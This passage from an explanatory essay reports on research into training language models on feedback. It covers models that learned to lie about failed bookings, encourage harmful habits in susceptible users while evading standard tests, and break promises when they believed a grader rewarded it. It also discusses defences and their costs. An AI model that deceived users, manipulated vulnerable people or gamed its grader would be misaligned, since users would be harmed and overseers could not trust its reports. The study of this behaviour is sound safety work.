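Months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown in simulation that such training could lead to behavior much more extreme than flattery. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training. In each round, another model played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained Llama to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

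The researchers tried four settings, and in each the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one, the agent had to book flights, hotels or tickets with a tool that always failed, though the user could not see this. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or smoking and rated it highly if it supported the habit, so it learned to do that. In the other two, the model learned to nudge hesitant users towards harmful choices and to agree with extreme political opinions.

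Not everyone wants a therapist to encourage their addiction, so Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy chatbot's users sensible and only 2 per cent susceptible. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2 per cent while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because susceptible users' background information described them as, for example, easily led.

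The sensible 98 per cent of users could not outvote the rest, because they never received a bad answer to vote against. Suppose an encouraging reply gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one with anybody else. It then gains points on average only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. Across the whole population the chance is 2 per cent, so encouraging everyone would lose nearly one point per user. But if a user has a trait that is 50 times as common among susceptible people as among others, the chance rises to just over half, and encouraging that user gains points on average.

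The targeting was imperfect when the clues were weaker. In one version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

The defences had limited success. Safety examples had little effect on the therapist's behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, although they improved its results on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the agent stopped lying about bookings and still talked people out of them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and one trained on a user population that was 2 per cent susceptible,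 because the tests contained none of the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

These results show what training on approval can produce, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. All the users were simulated, the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them susceptible, and the booking tool failed every time, which a real one would not. Larger models of the period, with up to 27 billion weights, learned similar behaviour.

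The study by Williams and colleagues applies more directly to a single teacher than other work on misleading feedback does. A paid judge is usually anonymous to the model, but a user reveals her habits and weaknesses as she talks. The researchers expect that training a separate model for each user would make the problem worse, though they did not test this. Such a model would not need to identify susceptible users, because it would have only one user. An attentive teacher could correct encouragement that she recognised as harmful, but she would have to check with the hotel to catch a false claim about a booking.

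### Siding with the grader

A model that behaves well under supervision may have learned what its users want, or it may have learned to satisfy whatever scores it. As long as the scoring is right, observers can't tell which from the model's behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores it.

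They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that graders reward single quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer double ones. The other read the reverse. The choice makes no difference to how a program runs. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

gap = single quotes when the grader wants them − single quotes when users want them.

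If the first copy used single quotes in 70 per cent of programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that always used single quotes would have a gap of zero, and one that followed its users' preferences would have a negative gap. Stating the preferences in the request would have been simpler, but a capable model might recognise that as a test.

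Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader in conflicts with users, with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European law. Their choices between the other three changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was an average over 14 sets of coding tasks, clear on some and weak or uncertain on others.

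Another experiment put honesty in conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, which it then needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

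In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference. The late version broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of them, so the striking change is the fall to 9 per cent. The model could keep its promise, but whether it did depended largely on what it thought would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

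Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests served as a check on the method. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The graders were programs, so the study doesn't show that human approval has the same effect. A single teacher is both user and grader, which removes the conflict between the two that Højmark and colleagues created, but she still can't always see whether the agent has done what she wants. If she starts with a model that already tries to satisfy the grader, her corrections may teach it what she checks. Even close attention won't reveal this unless she sometimes checks work the agent doesn't expect her to check.

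### What the defences cost

Research has shown that a few users can plant false content in a shared model through their feedback. Developers can weight feedback by each user's reliability, keep one user's lessons from affecting other users, or have people review new versions before release, but all three measures slow down learning.

Weighting delays lessons from newcomers, because the system needs several examples before it can estimate a user's reliability. BlenderBot 3's users rated so few messages that the chatbot would have had to send a typical user about 220 to collect ten ratings. Filtering also discards some good lessons. In the experiment by Ju and colleagues, it raised the error rate from 4 per cent to 5 or 6 per cent when all users were honest. Filtering also offers little protection against flattery, because users who enjoy being flattered may be reliable in other ways.

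Keeping each user's lessons separate stops a troll from harming anyone else, and nobody has to identify the troll first. But if a model has a fact wrong, a thousand users must each correct it, whereas a shared model could learn from the first few. Even OpenClaw-RL's three simulated users needed fewer sessions in total when they shared a model. Separation also doesn't protect a user whose own approval is teaching her agent to flatter her.

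Of the three, only human review could have stopped the GPT-4o update, and it nearly did. It works only if the reviewers can block a release. It is also slow. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while Cursor retrained its code editor's model on reactions collected in two hours or less. Review suits one shared model much better than many personal ones. Reviewing each of a million personal agents for an hour a month would take more than 6,000 full-time reviewers.

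Developers can reduce these drawbacks by limiting which lessons enter the shared weights, and when. A correction can take effect at once in the user's own conversation and stay in her notes. It needs to enter the shared weights only if it would help other people, and then it can wait until reliable users have confirmed it and reviewers have tested the new version. A dislike of bold text could stay in the notes permanently. A correction to a medical fact would reach everyone else weeks later, which could harm them if the old answer was dangerous.
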